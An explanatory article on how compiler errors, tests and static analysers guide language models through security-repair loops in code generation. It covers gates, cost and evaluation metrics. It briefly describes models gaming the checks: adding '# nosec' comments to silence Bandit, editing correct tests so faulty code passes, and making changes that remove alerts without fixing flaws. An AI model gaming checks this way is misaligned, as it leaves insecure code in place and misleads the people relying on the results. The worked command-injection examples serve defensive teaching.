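# Compiler, test and static-analysis feedback in code-generation loops for language models

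## What do a compiler, a test suite and a static analyser each reveal about a program?

In a code-generation loop, a large language model writes a program, other software checks it, and the model uses the results to revise it. One pass of checking, reporting and revising is called a round. A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A static analyser looks for faults in the source code without running it.

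Compilers and tests help show whether a program does what the task asks. Static analysers can check many things, including style, but these loops mainly use them to check for security flaws that an attacker could exploit. Some designs use an inner loop to fix compilation errors and failed tests, and an outer loop to fix the security flaws that the analyser reports.

A revision can hardly be better aimed than the report behind it, so it helps to set the reports side by side on one small piece of code. This Python function counts the lines in a text file:

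```python
import subprocess

def count_lines(filename):
    """Return the number of lines in a text file."""
    result = subprocess.run(f"wc -l {filename}", shell=True,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return int(result.stdout.split()[0])
```

The function builds a command, `wc -l` followed by the file name, and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The command counts the lines and prints the number, which the function returns.

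### Compiler errors and failed tests

A compiler error contains a file name, a line number, often a column, and a message. If the programmer had left out the bracket that closes the `subprocess.run` call, Python would fail to load the file and would report the line and the unclosed bracket. Such an error is certainly real, because the program cannot run, but its reported location is less certain. The compiler reports the point where the code stopped making grammatical sense, which may be several lines below the mistake. In C++, one mistake can also produce many messages, most of which disappear once the programmer fixes it.

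A clean compilation rules out more errors in some languages than in others. A C or Java compiler rejects undeclared variables and many type mismatches, such as text where the program needs a number. Python detects a misspelt variable name only when the line containing it runs. No compiler checks that `count_lines` counts lines rather than words.

The report of a failed test normally contains the test's name, the input, the expected value and the actual value. After a crash, it also contains a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the program crashed. Suppose a function counts lines with `wc -l`, which counts newline characters, and a test gives it a 14-line poem with no newline after the last line. The function returns 13 and the test fails. The model now has a concrete counterexample, which a compiler error does not provide, but it still does not know which line of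 code is faulty. It also cannot be sure that the program is wrong, because a person or a model wrote the test too, and one may reasonably define a line either way.

A passing test covers only the input it uses. `count_lines` compiles, and it passes every test if the test files all end in a newline and have simple names. Suppose a website lets visitors supply the file name, and a visitor enters `poem.txt; rm -r uploads`. A semicolon separates two shell commands, so the shell counts the lines of the poem and then deletes the folder `uploads`. The function returns 14, the correct answer, so even a test with this input would pass if it compared only the return value.

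Programmers call this flaw OS command injection. Ordinary tests tend to miss it because they follow the task description, which covers the inputs that legitimate users supply. Tests do sometimes reveal a symptom by accident. For example, a file called `my poem.txt` would make the function fail, because the shell treats the two words as two files. Putting double quotes around the name would make that test pass, but an attacker could still close the quotes and add a command.

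### What an alert contains

An alert is a single report from a static analyser. It identifies a rule and a line of code, and usually includes a message, a severity and a number for the type of weakness. For example, the open-source Python analyser Bandit flags the `subprocess.run` call in `count_lines`, with the label CWE-78 and a message that the call uses `shell=True`.

The label refers to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list of software and hardware weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation maintains (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025, *LLM-CSEC*). CWE-78 is OS command injection, and CWE-89 is SQL injection. Each CWE number denotes a type of mistake, while a separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists individual flaws in actual products. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) ranks weakness types using GitHub's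 method, which rates each type by the 75th percentile of the severity scores of its known CVEs. This method gives CWE-78 a score of 8.9 out of 10.

For a model that has to revise the code, an alert has an advantage over a failed test because it points to a line and the rule suggests the kind of fix (here, passing the file name as a separate argument without a shell). But an alert doesn't include a failing input, so it does not establish that anyone could attack the program. Bandit flags the line even if the rest of the program only calls `count_lines` with names from its own fixed list, in which case the line is harmless.

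### From patterns to data flow

Whether an analyser can tell the harmless case from the dangerous one depends on how much of the program it takes into account. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) explain in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that Bandit builds the abstract syntax tree of a Python program and runs security plugins on it. The tree represents the grammar of the code, so a function call is a node with branches for its name and each argument. The relevant plugin looks for calls that start a process and have the argument `shell` set to `True`, but it does not check where the file name came from.

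Semgrep works at a similar depth in its basic use, but its rules are declarative. A rule looks like the code it should match, with placeholders for the parts that may vary, so a rule for this case is roughly "any `subprocess` call with `shell=True`". A security team can write one in minutes, without programming a plugin. Lunghi and colleagues used a published set of 225 rules in their experiments.

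CodeQL, which GitHub develops, turns source code into a database and runs queries on it. The database includes data-flow graphs, which record how values move through the program. Its security queries rely largely on taint analysis, the tracing of untrusted data. For example, a web application might have a function that reads a file name from a visitor's request and passes it to `count_lines`. The analysis marks the value as tainted at the request (the source), follows it into `count_lines` and the command string, and raises an alert when it reaches the shell call (the sink). If the value passes through a check that CodeQL recognises as making it safe, CodeQL stops tracing it and raises no alert.

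Morkonda and colleagues asked several models for a web function that opens the image named in the URL. Google's Gemini wrote code that put the name into a file path without checking it, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` could fetch a system file. CodeQL flagged this as path traversal (CWE-22). IBM's watsonx used a library function that prevents access outside a given folder, and CodeQL raised no alert.

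This deeper analysis can miss vulnerabilities in code fragments, which many experiments with code-generation loops use. If CodeQL analyses `count_lines` without a surrounding web application, its standard query for command injection has no source to start from and reports nothing, whereas Bandit and Semgrep flag the line in either case.

Deeper analysis does not guarantee coverage either. Morkonda and colleagues looked for twelve types of weakness. CodeQL's queries found no instances of six of them, and no query covered three of those six. Lunghi and colleagues add that pattern rules cannot detect errors in business logic, missing authorisation checks or flaws that depend on behaviour at run time. A missing authorisation check is difficult to detect because the fault is an absent line of code.

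### Why the code has to compile first

For C and C++, CodeQL's standard mode also needs a real build, because the text of a C file does not fully determine its meaning. Header files supply types and function declarations, macros rewrite parts of the text before compilation, and build settings determine which parts are compiled. CodeQL runs alongside the build and records each file as the compiler processes it, so a file that does not compile has an incomplete entry in the database or none. GitHub also offers a mode without a build, but it has to infer the missing information and can be less accurate. Python files do not need a build, but they do need to parse.

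A loop for C or C++ has to get the program to compile before the security check, and again after each security edit. It also has to distinguish an analysis that raised no alerts from one that never ran. The same problem arises in Python. When Lunghi and colleagues re-implemented an earlier repair loop, they made it discard candidate programs that did not parse, because an analyser reports nothing on such code and the broken candidates would have looked clean.

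### False alarms and missed flaws

An alert on secure code is a false positive, and a flaw that raises no alert is a false negative. False positives lower precision, the share of flagged programs that are insecure. False negatives lower recall, the share of insecure programs that the analyser flags.

Suppose a model writes 100 working programs, of which 40 are insecure. The analyser flags 30 programs, 20 of which are insecure. Its precision is 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent, and its recall is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent. In a feedback loop, the 10 false positives prompt the model to change secure code, which risks breaking it. The model gets no feedback from the analyser about the 20 false negatives, so recall limits what that feedback can achieve.

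Precision means little without the base rate, which is the share of all programs that are insecure. In this example the base rate is 40 per cent, so an analyser that picked programs at random would reach a precision of about 40 per cent. Lunghi and colleagues found a real case with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a recent open-weight model. They used BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications that runs attacks against the finished program. Of 166 working applications, 68 were exploitable. Semgrep flagged 57, of which only 22 were exploitable. Its precision was therefore 38.6 per cent against a base rate of 41.0 per cent, so a flag did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. The most frequent alert concerned a network setting that the tasks required.

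Recall in that case was 32.4 per cent, but the figure varies widely with the tasks. On SecEvalPlus, a set of Python problems with security tests, the analysers flagged between 4.2 and 5.6 per cent of the working but insecure programs, depending on the model. On RiskyPy, which includes only tasks on which an analyser had flagged a model's solution, recall was between 80.0 and 93.8 per cent. The same tools produced both results, so it is unwise to quote a single recall figure for an analyser. Even the low figures overstate how many flaws the analysers catch, because they count whole programs. A flagged program may contain a second flaw that no rule matches, and removing the flagged pattern leaves that flaw in place.

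### How often models write code that works and is insecure

The base rates in the same study indicate that the problem is common. Besides the 41.0 per cent on BaxBench, between 62.0 and 87.3 per cent of the working programs on SecEvalPlus failed at least one security test. The highest rate was for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small, older model.

Stronger models also write code that works but is vulnerable. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks. The models solved 83 to 95 per cent of the tasks correctly, but only 24 to 36 per cent of the answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. For every model, at least 47 per cent of the tasks therefore ended in code that worked but was vulnerable. The security vendor Checkmarx paid for the study and said that it did not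 design the tests. Each task targets a particular flaw, so the rate of vulnerable code in everyday programming is probably lower.

Veracode, a vendor of code scanners, publishes a longer series. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in four languages, each open to one of four weaknesses, with prompts that don't mention security. In October Veracode (2026) announced that the average share of secure results had reached 62 per cent, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol highest at 73 per cent. The only functional check is for syntax, so these figures don't show how much of the code works. Veracode assesses security with its own static analyser, so false positives lower a model's score and false negatives raise it.

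The rates behind the average also vary widely. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) breaks down the October results by weakness: 87.4 per cent secure for cryptography and 83.7 per cent for database injection, but 18 per cent for cross-site scripting (hostile script in a web page) and 12.6 per cent for log injection (forged entries in a log file). These four rates average 50.4 per cent, well below the headline figure, and Vonk found no published weighting that would explain the difference. The number of models also grew from 11 in July to 18 in October, so the added models may account for part of the rise from July's 56 per cent.

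Log injection is hard for both models and shallow analysers because they have to follow a user's input through several functions to the log. Without data-flow analysis, a rule can either flag every log call that contains a variable, which gives the model many false positives, or flag none of them.

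## How does a loop with an inner correctness stage and an outer security stage work?

A loop that uses compiler, test and static-analysis reports needs an order for acting on them and a rule for when a security fix breaks a test. In the nested design, the outer loop sends every security edit back through the inner loop to be compiled and tested before the analyser runs again.

Visible tests are the tests that the loop may use. An evaluator can hide other tests and use them only to judge the final program. In the pseudocode below, `k` is the maximum number of repairs per visit to the inner loop, and `m` is the maximum number of outer rounds.

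```
best = inner_loop(model(task))               # first draft
if best fails a visible test: return best

repeat at most m times:                      # outer loop
    alerts = analyser(best)
    if there are no alerts: return best
    edit = model(task, best, chosen alerts)  # security edit
    edit = inner_loop(edit)
    if edit passes every visible test
       and has fewer alerts than best:       # the gate
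        best = edit
return best

inner_loop(program):
    repeat at most k times:
        report = compile program and run visible tests
        if report is clean: return program
        program = model(task, program, report)
    return program
```

If the draft still fails a test after `k` repairs, this version stops and returns it. A more careful version would return the candidate that passed the most tests, or continue to the security stage anyway.

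When the loop rejects a security edit, the next round starts again from `best`. The prompt should explain what went wrong, or the model may well produce the same edit again. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) adds the reason for each rejection to the next prompt. *LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) also raises the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, by 0.1 when errors persist.

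### What the loop can cost

Each visit to the inner loop begins with a call that produces a new program, either the draft or a security edit. Up to `k` repairs can follow, so a visit takes at most k + 1 calls. The loop makes one visit for the draft and one for each of the `m` outer rounds. In the worst case it therefore makes

(m + 1)(k + 1)

model calls, which is 16 for k = m = 3. The two limits multiply, so raising both from 3 to 5 takes the ceiling from 16 to 36. A task can also cost far less. A draft that passes its tests and raises no alert costs one call. The analyser runs at most m + 1 times, because it only has to check programs that already pass the tests.

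### An invented example

Suppose a website lets its users archive files by typing a name pattern such as `*.txt`, in which the asterisk stands for any characters. (This example is invented.) One visible test checks that `archive("notes.txt")` packs a single file, and another that `archive("*.txt")` packs every text file in the folder. The model's first draft is:

```python
def archive(pattern):
    """Pack the files that match pattern into backup.tar."""
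    subprocess.run(f"tar -cf backup.tar {pattern}", shell=True, check=True)
```

The program `tar` packs files into one archive, and `check=True` makes Python raise an error if `tar` fails. Python loads this file without an error, but both tests fail because `subprocess` is not defined. The inner loop passes the error message to the model, which adds `import subprocess` at the top of the file. Both tests now pass, because the shell replaces `*.txt` with the names of the matching files before it starts `tar`.

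Now the analyser runs for the first time. Bandit flags the shell call with high severity, and the alert is correct: as with `count_lines`, a user can add a second command after a semicolon. The model responds by replacing the command string with a list of arguments, which Python hands to `tar` without a shell:

```python
    subprocess.run(["tar", "-cf", "backup.tar", pattern], check=True)
```

This removes the injection, but it also removes the shell's treatment of the asterisk. `tar` looks for a file whose name is literally `*.txt`, finds none and stops with an error, so the second test fails. Back in the inner loop, the model receives the failed test and expands the pattern in Python:

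```python
import glob
import subprocess

def archive(pattern):
    """Pack the files that match pattern into backup.tar."""
    names = glob.glob(pattern)
    subprocess.run(["tar", "-cf", "backup.tar", *names], check=True)
```

Both tests pass and the high-severity alert has gone. The loop has used four calls out of a possible 16.

The program is still vulnerable to argument injection (CWE-88). Suppose users can also upload files, and one uploads an empty file named `--remove-files`. The next time a user archives `*`, `tar` receives that name as an argument and reads it as an option. In the GNU version, which most Linux systems use, this option deletes the original files after packing them. The rule that flagged the shell call no longer matches anything, so the loop stops and returns the program. Putting `./` in front of each name would have prevented this.

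*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a similar real task, a function that has to run `ls -l` on a directory that the user names. One prompting method produced five programs that all resisted the attack, but four of them did not work because they refused valid directories. The paper's own system, SecGent, called `ls` through an argument list, and all five of its programs worked and resisted the attack. The argument list was enough for this task because a directory name needs no wildcard.

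### What the gate guarantees

A gate is a rule that keeps a revision only if stated checks pass. In the pseudocode, every visible test has to pass and the number of alerts has to fall. The gate comes after the inner loop so that the model can first fix any tests the security edit broke. If the gate ran right after the security edit, it would reject the argument list for failing the wildcard test, and the model would never reach the version with `glob`.

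Each accepted revision lowers the number of alerts by at least one, so if the first working program has five alerts, the gate can accept at most five revisions. The loop also cannot return to an earlier `best`, because that program has more alerts than the current one. The first `best` passes all the visible tests, and only a program that also passes them all can replace it, so the final `best` passes them all too.

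These guarantees need a strict comparison and fixed tests. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) also accepts revisions that only tie with the current program, so its loop can keep replacing the program without improving it until it runs out of rounds. One stage of LLMLOOP lets the model change the generated tests as well as the code when the two disagree. This is reasonable when the test is wrong, but the model can also make a faulty program pass by changing a correct test. SecGent avoids this by writing its tests before any code exists and freezing them.

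A plain count of alerts can also be misleading. In the archive example, the gate accepts the `glob` version only if the loop ignores Bandit's low-severity rules, which flag the import of `subprocess`, any process call without a shell, and any program named without its full path. With those rules on, the shell version raises two alerts and the `glob` version raises three, so the gate would keep the shell version, which contains the injection. A loop can avoid this by setting a minimum severity or weighting alerts.

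CodeCureAgent, which repairs alerts from the analyser SonarQube in Java projects, has a stricter gate. The project has to build, the alert under repair has to disappear without any new alert, and the test suite has to pass. Any revision that meets these conditions also lowers the count, but an edit that removes two alerts and adds one lowers the count and still fails. Because an edit can move an old alert to another line, CodeCureAgent maps the lines of the old file to those of the new one to avoid treating the alert as new. The mapping is cautious, so if the model deletes a flagged line and inserts the same line elsewhere, the alert counts as new.

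SecGent's gate uses a security test in place of an alert count. The model writes one functional test and one security test, and a program y scores f(y) and s(y) on them, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A revision y′ replaces y only if

f(y′) ≥ f(y) and s(y′) ≥ s(y), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

If a program starts with the worst score, (0, 0), this gate can accept at most two revisions. It also works on programs that fail their functional test, a case the gate in the pseudocode never has to handle.

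None of these gates protects behaviour that the visible tests don't cover. The shell version of `archive` also accepted two patterns at once, such as `*.txt *.md`, because the shell splits text at spaces. The `glob` version looks for a single name with a space in it and finds nothing. A hidden test with two patterns would reveal the regression, but the gate let it through. Real gates have the same gap. Of the 291 repairs that SecGent kept, 11 turned a program that passed the benchmark's own correctness and security tests into one that didn't. Gates still seem worth having. Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies in *Beyond Passing Tests* and found that loops driven by an analyser preserved correctness mainly when they had a gate based on tests or a similar score.

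A falling alert count also doesn't prove that the program has become safer. Bandit skips lines with the comment `# nosec`, so a model could add that comment to the shell call, pass every test and satisfy the gate while leaving the program insecure. Bandit has an option to ignore these comments, and a loop should use it.

### Nested, one after the other, or all in one prompt

A loop can also finish its correctness repairs and then make its security edits without returning to the correctness stage, or it can put all the reports into a single prompt. The table compares the three designs, where `r` is the number of revisions in the single-prompt design.

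| Design | Most model calls | With limits of 3 | If a security edit breaks a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | (m + 1)(k + 1) | 16 | The inner loop tries to repair it |
| One stage after the other | 1 + k + m | 7 | Nothing repairs it |
| All reports in one prompt | 1 + r | 4 | The next prompt includes the failed test |

Running one stage after the other takes little compute, but it would not have solved the archive task. The loop would have returned the program that fails on wildcards if it had no gate, and the program with the injection if it had one. LLMLOOP falls between this design and the nested one. It compiles the code, runs the given tests, then runs a static analyser, and it repeats the compilation stage after any later change.

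*Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (2026) describes a system that uses the single-prompt design. The system checks C programs with the compiler GCC, with CodeQL and with KLEE, a tool that explores many paths through a program by treating its inputs as unknowns. It adds all their messages to the prompt and allows up to three attempts. The advantage is that the model receives both constraints at once. For `archive`, a prompt that contained both the shell alert and the wildcard test might have led the model straight to `glob`. However, CodeQL can analyse little or nothing in a C program that does not compile, so the first prompts may contain only compiler errors.

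The evidence for combining reports is weaker than it looks. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models faulty Python code with different kinds of feedback. The models repaired 63.6 per cent of the programs with all the feedback in one prompt, 57.9 per cent with test results alone and 49.2 per cent with messages from the analyser Pylint alone. But the combined prompt also contained advice from a model that had access to the correct solution, and this advice alone reached 62.9 per cent, so the other reports added only 0.7 points. The tasks involved ordinary bugs, so they did not test whether presenting security alerts and failed tests together makes either harder to fix.

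Asking a model for correct and secure code at once can improve one while worsening the other. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks. When the prompt asked for working code, 94.2 per cent of the programs worked and 87.1 per cent were secure. When it also asked for secure code, the secure share rose to 91.2 per cent, but the working share fell to 88.8 per cent. The share that were both working and secure rose only from 86.7 to 87.9 per cent. The experiment varied the prompt, not the tool feedback, but the nested loop tries to manage the same conflict by handling one kind of failure at a time.

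### Should correctness come first?

Some of the reasons for checking correctness first are practical. CodeQL's standard mode needs C code that compiles, and the gate can't protect working behaviour until a program passes its tests. A security edit to a broken program is also wasted if the next repair rewrites the same lines.

SecGent's repairs turned 58 insecure programs into secure ones, according to the benchmark's tests. Of these programs, 48 also began to work at the same time, and 30 of those 48 had previously failed to build. The benchmark counts a program that fails to build as both broken and insecure, so much of the apparent security gain came from getting programs to run at all.

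Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, argue for the opposite priority, saying that in low-level code, removing unsafe behaviour often matters more than producing a program that compiles but is insecure. Their own system can put security first only to a limited extent, because it runs CodeQL only on code that compiles and gives all other code a quality score of zero.

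A better objection is that the first draft settles the approach. In the archive example, the model chose to call an external program, and every later repair kept that choice. Python's `tarfile` module can pack files without starting another program, so using it would have ruled out both the shell injection and the `--remove-files` problem. Once a draft passes its tests, little in the loop prompts the model to reconsider the approach, since each alert requires only a local change.

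The remedy is to include security information in the first prompt, without changing the order of the checks. Before SecGent writes any code, it retrieves the five CWE descriptions that seem most relevant to the task. Al Mamun and Uddin tested it on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five languages with both functional and security tests. Most of the improvement over a plain prompt came in the first drafts, before any repairs. With a plain prompt, 81.2 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's programs were both functional and secure. SecGent's first drafts reached 89.4 per cent, and its repairs raised this to 92.1 per cent. For Gemma-4-26B, a smaller open-weight model, the corresponding figures were 49.9, 72.3 and 77.1 per cent.

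Advice in the first prompt has to suit the task, though. A simpler method, which used the task text as the query to search for CWE descriptions, raised the average share of secure programs across four open-weight models from 54.2 to 70.4 per cent but lowered the share of working ones from 73.0 to 69.5 per cent. In one case, the model had to store a list of accepted languages in a web header, and it blocked the attack with a check so strict that it also rejected ordinary lists.

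### How many alerts to send, and which first

If the loop sends one alert per outer round and stops after three rounds (`m` = 3), a program with five alerts will still have some left unless a single edit removes several. Sending all five at once avoids this, but the gate then accepts or rejects the five changes together, so one bad change can cause it to reject four good ones. CodeCureAgent handles one alert at a time and gives each its own series of attempts, which takes an average of about four minutes and costs 2.9 US cents per alert.

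Blyth and colleagues compared sending the model one, two, three, five or all issues per round, using GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks with up to ten rounds. Their loop used Bandit for security and Pylint for style and other faults. At the start, Bandit flagged between 43 and 45 per cent of the programs. This fell to 15.3 per cent with one issue per round, and to between 13.4 and 14.9 per cent with the other settings. The number of issues sent made more difference to style. With one issue per round, 32.6 per cent of the programs still broke a style convention at the end, compared with 11.4 per cent with five.

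A likely reason is that the loop handled security alerts first. Blyth and colleagues gave each security alert a weight of 10 to 30, depending on its severity, and every other issue a weight of 3, and used these weights to choose which issues to send. About 90 per cent of the issues in the first drafts were unrelated to security, so a loop that handled one issue per round ran out of rounds before it reached them all. A loop that repairs only security alerts has a much shorter list, so the number it handles per round probably matters little.

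Some alerts are false alarms and should not go to the model as faults to fix. CodeCureAgent first has the model decide whether an alert is a false alarm. If so, it adds a comment that suppresses the alert and leaves the code unchanged. It dismissed 304 of 1,000 alerts this way. Joos and colleagues inspected 100 of the dismissals and agreed with 81. A wrong dismissal leaves the fault in place and hides it from later rounds, which is serious when the fault is a vulnerability. Only about 3 per cent of the alerts in this experiment concerned security, so the rate of agreement may not be the same for security alerts.

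### Raw or explained reports

Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, tested whether models make better repairs if GPT-4o first explains CodeQL's alert and suggests how to fix it. In one task, a function unpacked an archive without checking where its files would end up. Given only the raw alert, the model tidied up the file paths, but a path such as `../../x` could still lead out of the destination folder. Given the explanation, it added a check that every file stays inside that folder.

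The average benefit is smaller, and it does not appear on every benchmark. Yan and colleagues used eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. The figures below show by how many percentage points repair lowered the share of programs with the flaw that each task targets.

| Benchmark | Raw alert | Explained by GPT-4o | Explained by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| SecurityEval | 4.7 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
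| CyberSecEval | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Programs for CyberSecEval tended to have more types of weakness at once, so the explanations were longer and asked for several changes. Yan and colleagues suspect that weaker models made only some of these changes. StarCoder2-15B, for example, improved by 10.9 points with raw alerts but only 4.0 with explanations. CodeQL both supplied the alerts and judged the repairs, and these rates do not measure whether the programs still worked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes that removed alerts without fixing the weaknesses, or that broke the programs.

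An automatic loop may have no stronger model to explain the alerts. GPT-4o did at least as well with its own explanations as with raw alerts on two of the three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with its own explanations. On SecurityEval, 27.1 per cent of its programs had the target flaw after it used them, compared with 19.0 per cent after raw alerts and 24.0 per cent before any repair. Explanations also add one call per security edit, which raises the maximum for k = m = 3 from 16 calls to 19. Raw alerts are therefore a sensible default, with explanations added for alerts that remain after a first repair attempt.

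Compiler and test reports need trimming more often than explaining. CodeCureAgent extracts the relevant errors from the build output and gives the file, line and code that caused each one. It also removes everything outside the project from the stack traces of failed tests. But reports can also contain too little detail. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) found that on Java programs with logical errors, test reports did not help GPT-4o-mini significantly more than the message "The code is wrong. Please fix it." Their Java tests used `assertTrue`, which reports that a condition was false but leaves out the expected and actual values. They suggest that uninformative reports may partly explain the result. A loop's tests should at least print the expected and actual values.

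### Patch or rewrite

The model can return the whole program after each edit or only the changed part. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to use different formats and compared them on five sets of editing tasks. The model solved 57.1 per cent of the tasks on average when it rewrote the whole program. It solved between 14.1 and 37.7 per cent with patches that located each change by line number, because models are bad at producing exact line numbers, and 57.3 per cent with patches that replaced whole functions. When also trained to choose the shorter of a structured patch and a full rewrite, the model kept this accuracy and cut cost and waiting time on long programs by more than 30 per cent. A full rewrite is the simplest choice for a function as short as `archive`, but in a long file it makes sense to replace only the functions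 that change.

Full rewrites give the model more room to make changes that nobody asked for. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions and asked models to repair them. One function needed only a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and the result passed all the tests. Such rewrites are a problem for a gated loop because the gate cannot detect a change in behaviour that no visible test covers. In the same study, asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut unnecessary changes by about a third and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

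A loop can add the same request to its security prompts, as long as the wording does not limit the model to changing the flagged line. The alert on `archive` pointed to one line, but fixing it without breaking the wildcard also required a new import and a call to `glob`.

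## How can one tell whether the final program is both correct and secure?

Because a program can pass the visible tests and raise no alerts while still being wrong or insecure, an evaluator needs an oracle, which is whatever they take as the verdict on whether a program is correct or secure. It could be a set of hidden tests, for example, or an attack that either succeeds or fails. The most useful single measure is then the functional-and-secure rate:

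functional-and-secure rate = (tasks whose final program both works and is secure) / (all tasks)

A developer needs a program that is both correct and secure. The success rate is the share of all tasks for which the final program is both, and the total includes tasks for which the loop returned broken code or nothing.

### Why separate rates mislead

Suppose 70 of 100 programs are correct and 70 are secure. If these are the same 70 programs, the functional-and-secure rate is 70 per cent. If all 30 incorrect programs are secure, only 40 of the correct ones are secure, and the rate is 40 per cent. In general, if a fraction c of programs are correct and a fraction s of the same programs are secure, the functional-and-secure rate lies between c + s − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of c and s.

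Even these limits no longer apply when c and s come from different tasks, as they do in many evaluations. These evaluations measure security with CodeQL on prompts likely to lead to a particular flaw, and correctness on a general benchmark such as HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025; later published as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*) attributes this to the fact that most sets of security tasks have no functional tests, and general benchmarks are usually too simple to lead to a vulnerability.

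The table shows results for a hypothetical loop on 100 security-sensitive tasks. In this example, correctness on a separate set of ordinary tasks is 85 per cent both before and after the loop.

| Program | First draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 40 | 36 |
| Works but is insecure | 35 | 9 |
| Compiles, fails its tests, has no flaw | 5 | 20 |
| Compiles, fails its tests, has a flaw | 10 | 5 |
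| Does not compile | 10 | 30 |

The share of programs that were both functional and secure fell from 40 to 36 per cent. An evaluator who counts every program without an alert as secure would report that security rose from 55 to 86 per cent while correctness stayed at 85 per cent. Of the 86 programs counted as secure this way, 30 do not compile.

Excluding programs that do not compile does not solve the problem. The security rate then rises from 45 out of 90 (50 per cent) to 56 out of 70 (80 per cent), partly because the loop has broken programs that would otherwise count against it. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of this kind, which also excludes duplicates, and measures correctness on HumanEval. It also includes a check on a benchmark that scores correctness and security together.

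The percentage of working programs that are secure can also mislead, because it can rise while the number of programs that are both working and secure falls. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a coding agent built 28 BaxBench applications with Flask, a Python web framework. Without security guidance, 24 worked, and 18 of those (75 per cent) resisted every attack. With one kind of guidance, 16 of the 19 working applications did so (84 per cent), and with another kind, 15 of 18 (83 per cent). These numbers are small, and in two other runs the second kind of guidance raised the number of applications that were both working and secure, from 17 to 23 and from 16 to 20.

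Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss that had been hidden by scoring security and function separately. In its original evaluation, SafeCoder, a method that fine-tunes a model to write secure code, had made code much more secure with no loss of function. On *CWEval*, which tests both properties on the same tasks, SafeCoder cut the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that worked from 30.8 to 15.4 per cent, and the share that both worked and were secure from 13.8 to 7.4 per cent.

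### Circular scoring

Evaluation is circular when the same analyser guides the loop and grades the final program. The loop revises the program until the alerts disappear, so a low final alert count mainly shows that the loop has met its stopping condition.

Suppose, as before, that 40 of 100 working programs are insecure, and that an analyser flags 20 of the insecure ones and 10 of the secure ones. Suppose also that the loop clears all 30 alerts, fixes the 20 flagged insecure programs and breaks nothing. By the analyser's count, the share of secure programs rises from 70 to 100 per cent. The true share rises only from 60 to 80 per cent, because the analyser didn't flag the other 20 insecure programs. The true share would be lower still if some repairs only silenced the alert, for example with a `# nosec` comment, and left the program insecure.

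A second analyser can reveal when a loop's gains appear only in the analyser that guides it. Dai, Xu and Tao tested PromSec, a loop guided by Bandit, on 1,201 Python tasks. With two of the models, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, the number of secure programs rose after the loop according to Bandit but fell according to Bearer, another open-source analyser. Kadam compared an analyser loop with generating several programs and keeping the best-ranked one, using the same number of model calls for each. The loop did better only on counts from its own analyser.

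Grading with a different analyser from the one in the loop removes the direct circularity, but the second analyser can miss the same flaws. Dai, Xu and Tao checked a sample by hand and tabulated 42 programs, 21 of them insecure. CodeQL flagged 2 of the insecure programs, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Security tests can also become circular if the same tests are used for repair and grading. Al Mamun and Uddin avoided this by having SecGent repair programs against tests it had written itself and grading the results with CWEval's tests.

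### Security tests and running exploits

A CWEval task consists of a function signature and a description that does not mention security. Each task has functional tests, security tests and at least two reference solutions. One solution passes all the tests, and another passes the functional tests but fails a security test. The two solutions show that the task can be done securely and that a working solution can be insecure.

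The security tests run the program on hostile input and observe what happens. One might set a time limit to catch inputs that make the program hang, and another might check whether an attempted SQL injection changed the data. For C, a memory checker reports reads outside the permitted area. These tests do not depend on how the code is written, but a CodeQL rule for faulty checks on web addresses looks for particular string operations, such as `startswith`. Peng and colleagues found that this rule missed insecure programs that differed only slightly from the ones it caught, and flagged a secure one.

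CWEval results often appear as func-sec@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs for a task is both functional and secure. If c of n sampled programs have both properties, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so func-sec@1 is the functional-and-secure rate of a single attempt. Larger values of k answer a different question. If 20 of 100 programs are good, func-sec@1 is 20 per cent and func-sec@10 is about 90 per cent, but someone still has to identify the good program among the ten. A loop returns one program, so its result should be compared with k = 1.

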